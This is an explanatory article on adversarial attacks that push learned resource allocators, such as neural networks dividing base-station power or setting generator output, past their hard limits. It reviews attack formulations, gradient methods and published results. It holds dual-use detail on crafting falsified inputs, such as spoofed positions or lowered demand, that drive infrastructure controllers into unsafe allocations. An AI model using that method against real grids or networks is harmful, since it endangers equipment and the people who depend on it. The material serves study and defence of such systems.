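# Adversarial attacks that break the limits of learned resource-allocation systems

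## What is a learned resource allocator, and what does it mean to attack its limits?

A learned resource allocator is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps a description of a situation to a division of a limited resource, such as transmit power among phones, output among power stations, or server time among customers. Engineers use these models where an optimisation solver, the usual tool, takes too long. The allocation must stay within limits, such as a transmitter's maximum power, a generator's rated output, or a budget. It is feasible if it satisfies every limit and infeasible if it breaks any. In a violation attack, an attacker who can alter the allocator's inputs looks for a small change that turns a feasible allocation into an infeasible one.

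### Why a network replaces the solver

*Learning to Optimize* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2017) was an early proposal of this idea for wireless networks. Solvers for power control work in rounds, each involving compute-intensive operations such as inverting a matrix, but the answer is due within milliseconds because channels and users keep changing. The paper proposed treating the solver as a black box, running it offline on many simulated cases and training a neural network to reproduce its mapping from inputs to outputs. The trained network handles a new case in one pass through a few layers of simple arithmetic, which was orders of magnitude faster in the paper's simulations. Grid operators face a similar problem, since they must repeatedly choose generator outputs as demand shifts. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which a neural network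 answered about a hundred times faster than the solver.

A simple example of a learned resource allocator is a neural network that divides a base station's power among five phones. *Deep Learning Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (Sanguinetti, Zappone and Debbah, 2018) simulated four neighbouring cells, each with five phones and one base station with a large array of antennas ("massive MIMO"). Each base station can transmit at most 500 milliwatts in total. A phone that gets too little power has a slow connection, but too much power for one phone causes interference for others. To find the best division, a solver needs the average signal and interference strengths for every phone, and must then solve an optimisation problem that covers all four cells at once. The neural network skips both steps. It takes the two map coordinates of each of the 20 phones (40 numbers) and outputs the power for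 each of the five phones in one cell, plus their total (six numbers). The training and validation data contained 340,000 solved cases, and the paper's smaller network has only 6,373 adjustable parameters.

Training rewards only closeness to the solver's answer, which Sanguinetti and colleagues measured as a relative squared error. They added the sixth output, the total, to help the network respect the power limit. But the total is just one more number to imitate, and nothing in the network's final layer stops the five powers from adding up to more than 500 milliwatts. Suppose the solver gives each phone 100 milliwatts. A network that outputs 101 for each phone is off by 1 per cent and exceeds the cap by 5 milliwatts. A network that outputs 95 for each stays within the cap but gets a worse training score, because it is five times further from the solver's answer.

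The theory behind the method has the same gap. Sun and colleagues proved that a large enough network can match the output of any solver in a broad class to within any chosen tolerance, for every input in a bounded range. But when the solver's answer lies on a limit, the network can stay within that tolerance and still exceed the limit. They also gave a toy problem in which imitation fails altogether. It has two correct answers, one positive and one negative, and the solver's starting point determines which one it finds. A network trained on the solver's answers, without the starting point as an input, returned their midpoint, zero, every time.

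One common remedy adds a penalty to the training score whenever an output breaks a limit. This makes violations rarer on the training cases, but, as *Pinet* (2025) notes, it gives no guarantee once the network is in use. *FSNet* (2025) describes learned solvers as fast but often producing infeasible answers that may be unusable, and *HardNet++* (2026) still assumes that standard networks do not guarantee their constraints. All three papers propose designs that enforce the limits, which is a reason to stress the problem, but the lack of a guarantee also follows from what ordinary training optimises.

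### Four kinds of limit

The base station's five powers must satisfy the same limit wherever the phones are: ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ρ₄ + ρ₅ ≤ 500 mW. Anyone who sees the output can check this by adding the powers. An allocation's margin is the limit minus what the allocation uses, here 500 mW minus the sum. The margin is zero when the base station uses its whole allowance.

Other limits change with the situation. A water utility, for example, must supply at least what its customers draw, which varies by the hour. Whether an allocation meets this limit depends on the true state (the conditions when the allocation takes effect), but the allocator receives only the reported state (its input). If an attacker lowers the reported demand by a tenth, an allocation that is perfect for the reported state still leaves customers short. An exact solver given the same false figure would fail in the same way. But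 a solver that enforces the fixed cap never exceeds it, whatever phone positions it receives, so a breach of that cap comes from the learned model.

A limit can also apply to a total over time, c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ B, where c_t is the spending in period t and B is the budget. A firm with a cloud computing budget of 3,000 dollars a month exceeds it by spending 110 dollars a day for 30 days, but checking each day's allocation on its own can't catch this.

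The last kind of limit is an equation that must balance. In the power-grid problem that Venzke and colleagues study, generation minus consumption at every node must equal what flows away along the lines, so both a surplus and a shortfall violate the limit. Their neural network predicts the output of every generator except one, and a formula sets that one to meet the remaining demand. Total supply then always equals total demand, but the last generator has to offset the errors in all the other predictions, which may push it past its rated maximum. The grid's lines also have fixed caps, which are harder to check than the base station's cap because the flow on a line depends on demand as well as on the allocation.

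### Small changes chosen to do harm

Research on adversarial examples began with image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) coined the term for images altered too slightly for a person to see, in a way chosen to change a network's answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a network that correctly identifies a panda in one picture but misidentifies it in a second picture that looks identical.

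In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation for how small input changes can add up to a large change in output. If an output is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker can raise it by ε × m × n by moving every input by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. The shift grows with n even though ε stays the same. Random changes of the same size cancel on average. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train, and that this near-linearity is enough to make them vulnerable.

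The perturbation bound, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input. In the base-station example the inputs are coordinates in metres, so ε = 0.3 lets the attacker shift each phone's reported position by up to 30 centimetres east or west and 30 north or south, or about 42 centimetres diagonally. Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson studied the allocator of Sanguinetti and colleagues in two papers. The first, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in a Massive MIMO Network* (2021), suggests that an attacker could shift the positions by faking satellite-navigation signals. The second, *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022), justifies the size of the bound on the grounds that satellite positions are commonly off by a couple of metres, so a shift of half a metre can't be distinguished from ordinary error. This doesn't show that an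 attacker in the field could set 20 phones' reported positions that precisely, and the 2022 paper describes its assumptions, that the attacker knows every position and can alter the network's input, as a worst case.

What the attacker knows about the model matters as much as what they can change. In a white-box attack they know its full structure and parameters, while in a black-box attack they have no access to the parameters and may see only the model's answers, or nothing. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, covers these in separate sections of its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and has a third section on transferability, which connects them. The 2013 paper found that an example made to mislead one network often misleads another with a different design or different training data. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and send the resulting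 inputs to the real target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) used this method against commercial classification services from Amazon and Google. With 800 queries to each, it caused error rates of 96.19 per cent on Amazon's and 88.94 per cent on Google's.

Manoj and colleagues used the same method on power allocation, with a small network as the substitute and a larger one as the victim. In the 2022 procedure, both networks learn from the same training data. This black-box test somewhat favors the attacker, because a real outsider would first have to find or simulate comparable data.

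### The two standard gradient attacks

A white-box attacker can use the gradient to find directly which input changes do harm. The gradient of an output with respect to the inputs shows how fast the output rises as each input rises. The attacker can compute it with one backward pass through the network, the same procedure used in training to adjust the parameters.

Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method on this. It takes one step:

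x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

Here x is the original input, L is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each value in x, so each value moves up or down by the full ε. In image recognition, L is the network's error. In one test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a type of network that misclassified under 1 per cent of the clean images misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered ones.

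For the base station, Manoj and colleagues chose a simpler L, the sum of the five powers. To attack one cell, the attacker feeds the 20 true positions to the network, adds up the five powers it returns, and computes how that sum changes with each of the 40 coordinates. The attacker then shifts each coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the sum, runs the network again, and checks whether the new sum exceeds 500 milliwatts.

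One step is exact only if the network really is linear. In a curved network the best direction at the starting point may be a poor one half a metre away. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L) )

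The step size α is much smaller than ε, and clipping moves any coordinate more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. The method is called "descent" because increasing L is the same as descending on −L. In their 2021 experiments, Manoj and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 (one centimetre) each.

To test how well projected gradient descent finds bad inputs, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final error values lay close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that the search might miss isolated inputs with much higher error. Their evidence comes from two image collections, so it applies to allocators only by analogy. Projected gradient descent can show that an allocator's limit is breakable, but a failed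 attack doesn't prove that the limit is safe.

### How this differs from misclassification

An allocator returns a vector of quantities, and an attack on it succeeds if those quantities break a written rule. An image classifier picks one label from a list, so someone must know the right label to tell whether an attack succeeded. Manoj and colleagues didn't need to know the optimal division to score their attack, because they only had to add up five numbers and compare the sum with 500. Before attacking, they checked that the network's answers to all 500 unaltered test cases were feasible in all four cells, so every later breach came from the change in the input. The violation rate, which the papers usually call the attack success rate, is the share of attacked cases that end in a breach.

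Unlike a classifier's wrong label, a violation has a size, which is how far the allocation goes past the limit. The violation rate doesn't measure this, so totals of 501 and 900 milliwatts both count as one violation. For generators, Venzke and colleagues define violation size as the largest of the output minus its maximum, the minimum minus the output, and zero. A generator rated at 100 megawatts with a predicted output of 103 has a violation of 3 megawatts, and one inside its range has a violation of 0. An attack that pushes a few cases far over the limit may be much worse for the equipment than one that pushes nearly every case slightly over, even though its violation rate is lower.

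The defender can also use the written rule. A controller could add up the five powers and refuse or shrink any allocation above 500 before the transmitter acts on it, and Manoj and colleagues discuss such rescaling in the 2022 study. An output that breaks the limit is therefore at first an unusable instruction, and the harm depends on what lies between the network and the hardware. The check helps less when the limit depends on the situation, because a controller that compares the allocation with falsified demand will find no violation.

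In a quality attack, the attacker makes the allocation worse without breaking the limits. For example, an allocation that gives all five phones zero power meets the cap but provides no service. The 2022 study also considers attacks meant to lower total data rates, and cites earlier work in which altered inputs reduced the data rate of the worst-served user. The earlier 101-milliwatt allocation, by contrast, is infeasible but nearly ideal for the phones. Results for one aim are therefore weak evidence about the other. Whether an attack causes a violation or only a loss of quality also depends on which rules the operator has specified. If the operator promises every phone a minimum data rate, pushing one phone below that rate is a violation.

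The word "constraint" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings here. Much research on "constrained" adversarial attacks concerns limits on the attacker's input, and the goal is still misclassification. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025), the attacker alters a loan application or a record of network traffic, and the altered record must stay plausible. A loan application's debt-to-income ratio, for example, has to agree with its debts and income, or the fraud is easy to spot. An attack counts as successful only if the record obeys all such rules and the classifier gets it wrong. In a violation attack, the limits apply to the system's output, and the attacker tries to break them. An attack can involve both kinds of constraint. Manoj and colleagues require the shifted phones to remain at valid positions, which limits the input, while the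 attack tries to push the total power past the output limit of 500 milliwatts.

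## How is the attacker's goal written down, and why can a small input change be enough?

To search for a harmful input, the attacker needs a precise statement of what counts as success. Write f for the learned allocator, x for the true state and x′ for the reported state, so that f(x′) is the allocation the system carries out. Each limit then takes the form

g(f(x′), x) ≤ 0

where g is the amount used minus the amount allowed. For the base station with a 500-milliwatt cap, g is the sum of the five powers minus 500. An allocation of 490 gives g = −10, which is a margin of 10 milliwatts, and an allocation of 505 gives g = 5, which is a violation of 5 milliwatts. Where the rule sets a minimum, such as a town's water demand, g is the amount required minus the amount supplied. A system with many limits has one function for each (g₁, g₂ and so on), and an allocation is feasible only if none of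 them is positive. An equation such as "supply equals demand" becomes two limits, one against a surplus and one against a shortage, and a feasible allocation has no margin on either.

### The smallest change and the largest violation

The attacker can pose the search in two ways. The smallest-change problem asks how little the report has to move before some limit breaks:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to gᵢ(f(x′), x) > 0 for at least one i

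The double bars stand for the size of the change. The largest-violation problem fixes the perturbation bound ε and asks how much damage fits inside it:

maximise the largest gᵢ(f(x′), x) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Raising ε cannot reduce the largest violation, because every change that was allowed before is still allowed. The smallest change that causes a violation is the value of ε at which the largest violation first rises above zero. An engineer who knows how far someone could falsify a report without detection needs the largest violation at that ε. Finding the smallest change doesn't require knowing this limit, and it gives a single number for comparing two allocators.

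For the base station, Manoj and colleagues combine the two problems. They look for the smallest shift in the phones' positions that takes the total power above 500 milliwatts, with no coordinate moving by more than ε. They describe this problem as intractable and use gradient attacks instead. The fast gradient sign method moves every coordinate by the full ε, so in effect it gives a quick approximate answer to the largest-violation problem rather than finding the smallest shift.

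The size of a change also needs a definition. Manoj and colleagues use the largest change to any single input, which suits an attacker who can falsify every report a little. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, adds up the changes to all the inputs, which favours altering only a few of them. Parker's network predicts the voltages and power flows that result from given generator settings on a 14-node test grid, which otherwise requires solving the grid's physical equations, but it does not allocate resources. Parker poses both problems, searching for the largest prediction error within the permitted settings and for the smallest change in settings that produces an error of a required size. The second search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, and in most of those it changed only one or two settings. In one case, it only had to change a single generator's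 voltage setting by 4 per cent of its nominal value.

Finding a harmful change is much easier than proving that no smaller one exists. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, looked for the smallest change in electricity demand that leaves a grid with no feasible set of generator outputs. On a 14-node grid, the commercial solver Gurobi found the right answer within an hour but could not prove any lower bound above zero in that time. They also point out that, strictly, no smallest violating change exists. An allocation exactly on the limit is still feasible, so violating changes can get as close to the threshold size as the attacker likes but never reach it.

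### Which state belongs in the limit

The formula g(f(x′), x) contains both states because the allocator acts on the report while the consequences depend on the truth. Suppose a town draws 100 megalitres of water a day, an attacker lowers the reported demand to 90, and the network supplies 89. Measured against the report, the shortage is 1 megalitre. Measured against the true demand, it is 11. The difference shows up if the violation is split into two parts:

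g(f(x′), x) = g(f(x′), x′) + [g(f(x′), x) − g(f(x′), x′)]

The first part, 1 megalitre, is the network's error, because its allocation fell short of even the reported demand. The bracketed part, 10 megalitres, comes from the false report and would be the same for an exact solver. Scoring an attack with g(f(x′), x′) therefore misses most of this shortage.

For a fixed cap, the bracket is always zero because the base station's limit doesn't depend on the phones' positions. Using the true or the reported positions in g makes no difference.

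Researchers in reinforcement learning make the same separation. There the model is a policy, which repeatedly observes a situation and picks an action as the situation develops. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) let the attacker corrupt only what the policy observes, which they compare to a faulty sensor. The environment's next state and the cost that counts towards the safety limit still depend on the true state.

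Chevalier and Wheeler study a different kind of failure, in which the demand itself changes and is reported accurately. They ask when the limits become impossible for any allocator to satisfy. In a violation attack, a feasible allocation normally exists, but the allocator returns an infeasible one. A test that changes x and x′ together without first checking that a feasible allocation exists would confuse the two kinds of failure.

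A check can also fail if an operator uses a network like Parker's to judge whether settings are safe. Parker's smallest-change search looks for settings where the network predicts a voltage at or above the lower limit of 0.94 (as a fraction of nominal voltage) but the physical equations give 0.90 or less. Every successful search therefore found settings that the network would pass but that would break the limit. The check fails here because the network approximates g incorrectly, even though no one has falsified a report.

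### What the attacker maximises

Image attacks usually increase the network's error, but an allocator's error can grow without breaking the power cap. If the solver gives each phone 100 milliwatts, an output of 95 per phone has a larger error than 101, yet only 101 breaks the cap. Manoj and colleagues instead increased the total power, which avoids this problem. With a fixed cap of 500 milliwatts, the violation is the total minus 500, so both have the same gradient.

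Maximising the excess over the cap, max(0, total − 500), fails at the first step if the attacker starts from a feasible allocation. The excess is zero there and stays zero under any tiny change, so its gradient is also zero. The fast gradient sign method shifts each input by ε times the sign of the gradient, so it leaves the inputs unchanged. Designers use measures of this kind on purpose when they train or correct allocators. In *Learning to Optimize Under Constraints with Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the training penalty is zero when an output breaks no limit and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation. *HardNet++*, which repairs a network's output in repeated steps, likewise gives a satisfied limit no weight in its violation measure or in the gradient. This suits designers because they start from an infeasible output and want to stop once it is feasible.

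A yes-or-no test for infeasibility is even worse. The 2021 paper notes that such a penalty has zero gradient everywhere, so training could escape an infeasible answer only by chance, and an attacker using it could find one only by chance. The remedy is to drop the "max(0, …)" and use g itself, which is negative inside the limit and has a gradient that still shows the direction of the boundary.

With several limits, the attacker can maximise the largest gᵢ, but a gradient step then follows only the limit that is closest to breaking at that moment. Suppose one power line has a margin of 1 megawatt and the attacker can add at most 0.5 to its flow, while another has a margin of 2 and the attacker can add 3. The gradient step targets the first line, even though only the second can be overloaded. Maximising the sum of the gᵢ can also fail, because a fall in one can offset a rise in another. It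 is safer to attack each limit separately and keep the best result. Manoj and colleagues do this for their four cells, computing a separate set of false positions for each, and Chevalier and Wheeler similarly compute the smallest change for each limit in turn.

Limits in different units can be compared only on a common scale. *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2021), which trains networks to choose generator outputs, divides each margin by the size of its limit. On that scale, 3 megawatts of room on a 100-megawatt generator counts for ten times as much as 3 megawatts on a 1,000-megawatt one.

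An attacker can also target a limit by using a slack variable. In ordinary optimisation, slack is an extra quantity s that loosens a limit from "use ≤ cap" to "use ≤ cap + s", with a penalty on s, so that the solver can still return something when no feasible answer exists. *A Constraints-aware Antagonistic Controller with Disturbance-adaptive Attacks* (Siyyal, Maestre and colleagues, 2025) adapts this for an attacker who has taken over a drone's motor commands. This attacker controls the drone directly rather than deceiving a learned model, but the same choice of objective applies to attacks on learned models. Earlier attacks of this type maximised the objective that the drone's normal controller minimises, and any broken safety limit was a side effect. The newer attack gives each limit its own slack and penalty, with low penalties for the limits it targets and high penalties for those it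 protects.

In the paper's simplest example, the state is one number that should stay between −5 and 5, and the command is between −1 and 1. The cost-maximising attack kept setting the command to +1 and ended with a cost of 50.4. The attack aimed at the limits set it to −1, which pushed the state below −5 and ended with a cost of 47.3. The most costly command can therefore differ from the one that breaks a given limit. The practical gain from aiming at the limits is less clear. Both attacks tipped the simulated drone to 90 degrees, and the paper acknowledges that their results look similar in its plots.

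The slack formula also doesn't literally reward a violation. Its optimiser minimises the price paid for slack, which pushes the slack towards zero. The paper suggests setting a floor, such as s ≥ 1, to force at least one unit of violation. But "use ≤ cap + s" only permits use above the cap, so a floor on s doesn't compel it. To reward a violation, the slack has to go on the other side:

maximise s subject to gᵢ(f(x′), x) ≥ s and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

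For a single limit, this is the same as maximising gᵢ. Slack is more useful in the smallest-change problem, where the attacker can fix s at, say, 5 milliwatts and look for the smallest shift that produces a violation of at least that size. Parker's requirement that the true voltage fall at least 0.04 below its limit works the same way and excludes violations too small to matter.

### Why good allocations sit close to the limit

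If more of a resource always helps, the best allocation uses all of it, so its margin below the cap is zero. If an allocation left some unused, giving the remainder to someone who benefits would improve the result without breaking the cap.

In a mobile network this needs more care, because extra power for one phone interferes with others. The solver in the base-station example maximises the product of the phones' signal quality, where each phone's quality is its signal divided by interference plus background noise. Raising every power in all four cells by the same proportion, say 10 per cent, raises signal and interference by that proportion but leaves the noise unchanged, so every phone's quality improves. The solver will therefore always bring at least one base station to its cap, though this argument doesn't show that all four reach theirs. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based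 Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (Sahay, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) goes further for the same allocation problem, using training data in which the total in each target is exactly the cap.

A network that imitates such targets is trained towards the edge of the permitted region, where any error in the wrong direction breaks a limit. Zhao and colleagues report the same problem in power grids, where earlier networks' outputs could break limits, especially binding ones, which are the limits that the optimal solution uses in full. They add that a heavily loaded grid has many binding limits.

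The simplest version of this account doesn't explain why Manoj and colleagues found every unaltered test case feasible. If a network's totals scattered evenly around 500 milliwatts, about half of its allocations would be infeasible without any attack. If their targets also summed to exactly 500, their networks must have learned totals slightly below that, leaving a small margin whose size the paper doesn't report. It is therefore unclear how much of the attack's success came from small margins and how much from the networks' sensitivity to their inputs.

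Designers can also create a margin deliberately. Zhao and colleagues tighten each limit by a fraction η before generating the training answers, so a cap e becomes e(1 − η). With η = 0.02, the base station's network would learn to stay within 490 milliwatts, and an error of up to 10 milliwatts would not break the 500-milliwatt cap. But η can't be too large. If a grid has 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity and peak demand is 950, tightening capacity by more than 5 per cent leaves no feasible answer at the peak. The margin also means that the network imitates allocations that are slightly worse than the best.

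The zero-margin argument fails when the cap isn't binding. If a firm has a monthly computing budget of $3,000 but only $1,800 worth of useful work, it has a margin of $1,200, which a small error won't use up. Liu and colleagues exclude the equivalent case in reinforcement learning, where the policy that earns the most reward already satisfies the safety limit. They prove that in the remaining cases the best policy's expected total cost equals the limit.

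Even when the cap is slack, however, other limits may have no room, so an allocator's exposure has to be assessed separately for each limit. A water utility that pays for each litre it pumps will supply exactly what its customers draw, which leaves no margin against a shortage even if it has plenty of spare pumping capacity. In a grid that minimises cost, the cheapest generator often runs at its maximum even when total capacity far exceeds demand.

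Besides a small margin, an attack needs an allocation that responds to the false input. Splitting the base station's power equally gives each phone 100 milliwatts wherever it is. The margin is zero, but no false position can change the total. Sahay and colleagues mention this equal split as a simple policy that is far from optimal. An allocator has to respond to its inputs to be useful, and an attacker exploits that response. Liu and colleagues prove that corrupting a single observation can raise the expected cost by at most an amount proportional to ε times the rate at which the policy changes with its observations, so the attack has no effect if either is zero.

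### A worked example

Take an allocator with four inputs and a cap of 10 units. On the true inputs it allocates 9.8, so the margin is 0.2. The gradient of the total is (0.5, −0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which means that raising the first input by a small amount raises the total by half that amount, raising the second lowers it by 0.3 times the amount, and so on. For small changes δ₁ to δ₄,

total ≈ 9.8 + 0.5δ₁ − 0.3δ₂ + 0.4δ₃ + 0.3δ₄

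The attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.2. The best choice is to raise the first, third and fourth inputs by 0.2 and lower the second by 0.2. Each change then increases the total, which rises by 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30, to 10.1. This exceeds the cap by 0.1, or 1 per cent.

If each input moves by exactly 0.2 up or down, there are 16 possible patterns. Only one of them crosses the cap:

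| Inputs moved in the wrong direction for the attacker | Number of patterns | Change in total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +0.30 | 10.10 |
| Only the second, or only the fourth | 2 | +0.18 | 9.98 |
| Only the third | 1 | +0.14 | 9.94 |
| Only the first | 1 | +0.10 | 9.90 |
| Two or more | 11 | +0.06 or less | 9.86 or less |

Random errors of the same size would cause a violation in about one of every 16 trials of this allocator, while the attacker causes one every time. The result also depends on which inputs the attacker can alter. Altering only the first and third would raise the total by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is just too little to cause a violation.

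The smallest sufficient ε follows from the same numbers. The total rises by 1.5ε, and this has to exceed the margin of 0.2, so ε must exceed 0.2 / 1.5 = 0.133. In general,

smallest ε ≈ margin ÷ sum of the absolute gradient values

Halving the margin or doubling the sensitivity has the same effect, which is to halve the change the attacker needs.

Other measures of size change only the divisor. If size means the sum of all changes, as in Parker's search, the smallest attack changes only the most influential input, and the required sum is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Spreading the attack evenly over four inputs would require a sum of 4 × 0.133 = 0.533. If size means straight-line distance, the measure Chevalier and Wheeler use, the divisor is the length of the gradient, √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.768, and the required distance is 0.26. Their formula for a single grid limit, with the other generators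 held fixed, is likewise the margin divided by the length of the limit's gradient with respect to demand.

### More inputs widen the gap between chosen and random changes

Suppose n inputs each have a gradient value of the same size, m. Chosen changes of size ε then raise the total by ε × m × n, as in the weighted sum of Goodfellow and colleagues, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by only ε × m × √n (the standard deviation). The chosen attack is therefore √n times as strong as a typical random change, which means twice as strong with 4 inputs, about 6 times with 40, and 100 times with 10,000.

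The effect on the odds is much larger. Suppose an allocator has the same margin of 0.2 but 40 inputs, each with a gradient value of 0.375, the average size in the four-input example. An ε of 0.02 then gives the attacker the same rise as before, 0.02 × 40 × 0.375 = 0.30. A random pattern crosses the cap only if at least 34 of the 40 inputs move the right way, which occurs about once in 240,000 trials, compared with once in 16 with 4 inputs. Someone testing this allocator with ordinary random noise would almost certainly conclude that it is safe.

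The base-station network also has 40 inputs, and Manoj and colleagues compared the attack on it with a random baseline. The baseline moves each input by the same ε as the attack but chooses plus or minus with equal probability, so only the direction differs. The attack broke the cap far more often. The factor of √40 is an upper limit for that network, because some inputs must matter more than others. With unequal gradients, the advantage is the sum of the absolute gradient values divided by the gradient's length. In the four-input example this is 1.5 / 0.768 = 1.95, just under 2. If a single input had all the influence, the advantage would fall to 1, and a random sign would be harmful half the time.

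Adding inputs doesn't always make an allocator easier to break. The calculation assumed that each input's influence stays fixed as the number of inputs grows. If an allocator responds only to the average of its inputs, each input's influence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the chosen attack gains nothing from extra inputs. The effect of random noise still shrinks, so the gap between the two widens and random tests make the allocator look safer, even though the attack is as strong as before.

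### Where the linear estimate breaks down

All of these figures assume that the network is linear near the true input. Curvature adds a correction that grows roughly with ε², while the linear gain grows with ε, so the estimate is good for very small changes and gets worse as they grow. Suppose that, in the four-input example, the true rise along the attacker's chosen direction is 1.5ε − 3ε². At ε = 0.2 the rise is 0.18 instead of 0.30, and the total is only 9.98. The rise peaks at about 0.19 when ε = 0.25, so the total never reaches the cap in this direction. If the rise is instead 1.5ε + 3ε², the attacker crosses the cap at about ε = 0.109, below the linear estimate of 0.133. Because the estimate can be wrong in either direction, an operator can't treat 0.133 as a safe bound.

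Projected gradient descent handles curvature better because it recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can lower an input that it raised earlier. In white-box tests by Manoj and colleagues, multi-step attacks succeeded more often than the one-step attack, which suggests that their networks curve noticeably even over shifts of 10 to 30 centimetres.

Some networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is linear within each region of inputs, and its gradient jumps at the borders between regions. Zhao and colleagues use the same units to keep each output between its own minimum and maximum. When an output is pinned at its maximum, the local gradient is zero because tiny input changes have no effect, so an attacker can't tell from the gradient whether a somewhat larger change would move the output. The base-station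 networks don't clamp their outputs this way.

Parker's network has many of these kinks, which violate the solver's assumptions, but the solver still found a valid answer in 87 of 118 attempts. The 31 failures don't show that those cases are safe. Parker also held all electricity demand fixed during the search and expects that letting it vary would expose worse errors.

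## What happened when networks that divide transmit power were attacked?

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021) pushed the larger of two power-allocation networks over its 500-milliwatt cap in nine cases out of ten by moving 20 phones' reported positions by up to 28 centimetres each. Their 2022 follow-up found nearly the same rate. Random shifts of the same size broke the cap far less often. Most of the evidence on violation attacks against radio systems comes from these two papers and a third that uses the same data.

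### Two networks and two ways of sending the signal

Each of the four simulated cells is 250 metres across and has its own trained network. Manoj and colleagues tested two designs from Sanguinetti and colleagues, who had added the larger one to imitate the solver more closely. The small design has 6,981 adjustable parameters by the attack papers' count, and the large one has 202,373.

They also tested each design under two precoding schemes. Precoding is how a base station weights a phone's signal across its antennas, 100 in this case, so that the copies add up at the phone. Maximum ratio precoding (MR) makes the signal as strong as possible at the intended phone and ignores the interference this causes for others. Multicell minimum mean-square error precoding (M-MMSE) gives up some of that strength to reduce interference, including between cells. The cap and the inputs are the same under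 both schemes, but the best division of power differs, so each scheme needs its own trained networks.

In the main test, the attacker has full knowledge of the network and of every phone's position, and shifts the coordinates to raise the total power in one cell. Manoj and colleagues ran this attack on 500 arrangements of phones for each of the four cells, so each violation rate is a share of 2,000 attacks. The table compares the rates for projected gradient descent, which takes 40 small steps, with those for random shifts of equal size. A dash marks a number missing from the paper's text.

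| Network | Precoding | ε (metres) | Attack, 2021 | Random, 2021 | Attack, 2022 | Random, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 63% | 7% | 58% | under 5% |
| Small | M-MMSE | 0.3 | 85% | – | – | – |
| Small | MR | 0.3 | 46% | 2% | 48% | under 2% |
| Small | MR | 0.4 | 67% | 5% | – | – |
| Large | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 90% | 8% | 91% | 18% |
| Large | MR | 0.1 | 47% | 4% | – | – |
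| Large | MR | 0.2 | 85% | 9% | – | – |
| Large | MR | 0.3 | – | – | 96% | 15% |

The papers' summaries understate these results, giving maximum rates of 86 per cent (2021) and 85 per cent (2022), while the experiments reached 90 and 96 per cent.

Each rate is an average over four separate attacks, one per cell, each with its own false positions. An attacker who fakes satellite-navigation signals can give a phone only one false position at a time, so they would have to choose which cell to overload or look for a compromise that affects several. The papers don't measure how often a single set of false positions breaks the cap in all four cells.

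### Why some networks broke more easily

The large network was easier to break than the small one. Under MR, attacks with ε = 0.1 pushed the large network over its power cap about as often as attacks with ε = 0.3 did the small one. Manoj and colleagues call this an intuitive result of having more parameters. The choice of precoding also mattered, at least for the small network, where attacks with ε = 0.3 succeeded in 85 per cent of cases under M-MMSE and 46 per cent under MR. On the large network at ε = 0.2, the rates were closer, at 90 per cent under M-MMSE and 85 per cent under MR.

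A third paper from the same group suggests a reason. Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation*, write that networks trained for M-MMSE predict totals much closer to 500 milliwatts. These networks imitate the solver better but leave a smaller margin below the cap. The same could explain the large network's weakness, since imitating the solver more closely should also bring its totals closer to the cap. But none of the three papers reports the margins, so a stronger reaction to the inputs could equally be the cause.

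The choice of attack made less difference than the choice of network. Projected gradient descent had the highest rate in the white-box tests. A variant with momentum, which carries over a tenth of the previous direction at each step, did slightly worse but needed only 10 steps instead of 40. Both beat the single-step fast gradient sign method. Millán Santos and colleagues also tried Adam, an optimiser normally used to train neural networks, and got rates very similar to those of projected gradient descent. The similar results from two different search methods suggest that the reported rates are near the highest that gradient attacks can achieve on these networks.

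### Where the two papers disagree

Three settings appear in both papers. The attack rates differ by 1 to 5 percentage points, with the largest gap on the small network under M-MMSE (63 per cent in the 2021 paper, 58 in the 2022 paper). The results for random shifts differ more. On the large network under M-MMSE, random shifts broke the cap in 8 per cent of cases in the 2021 paper and 18 per cent in the 2022 paper.

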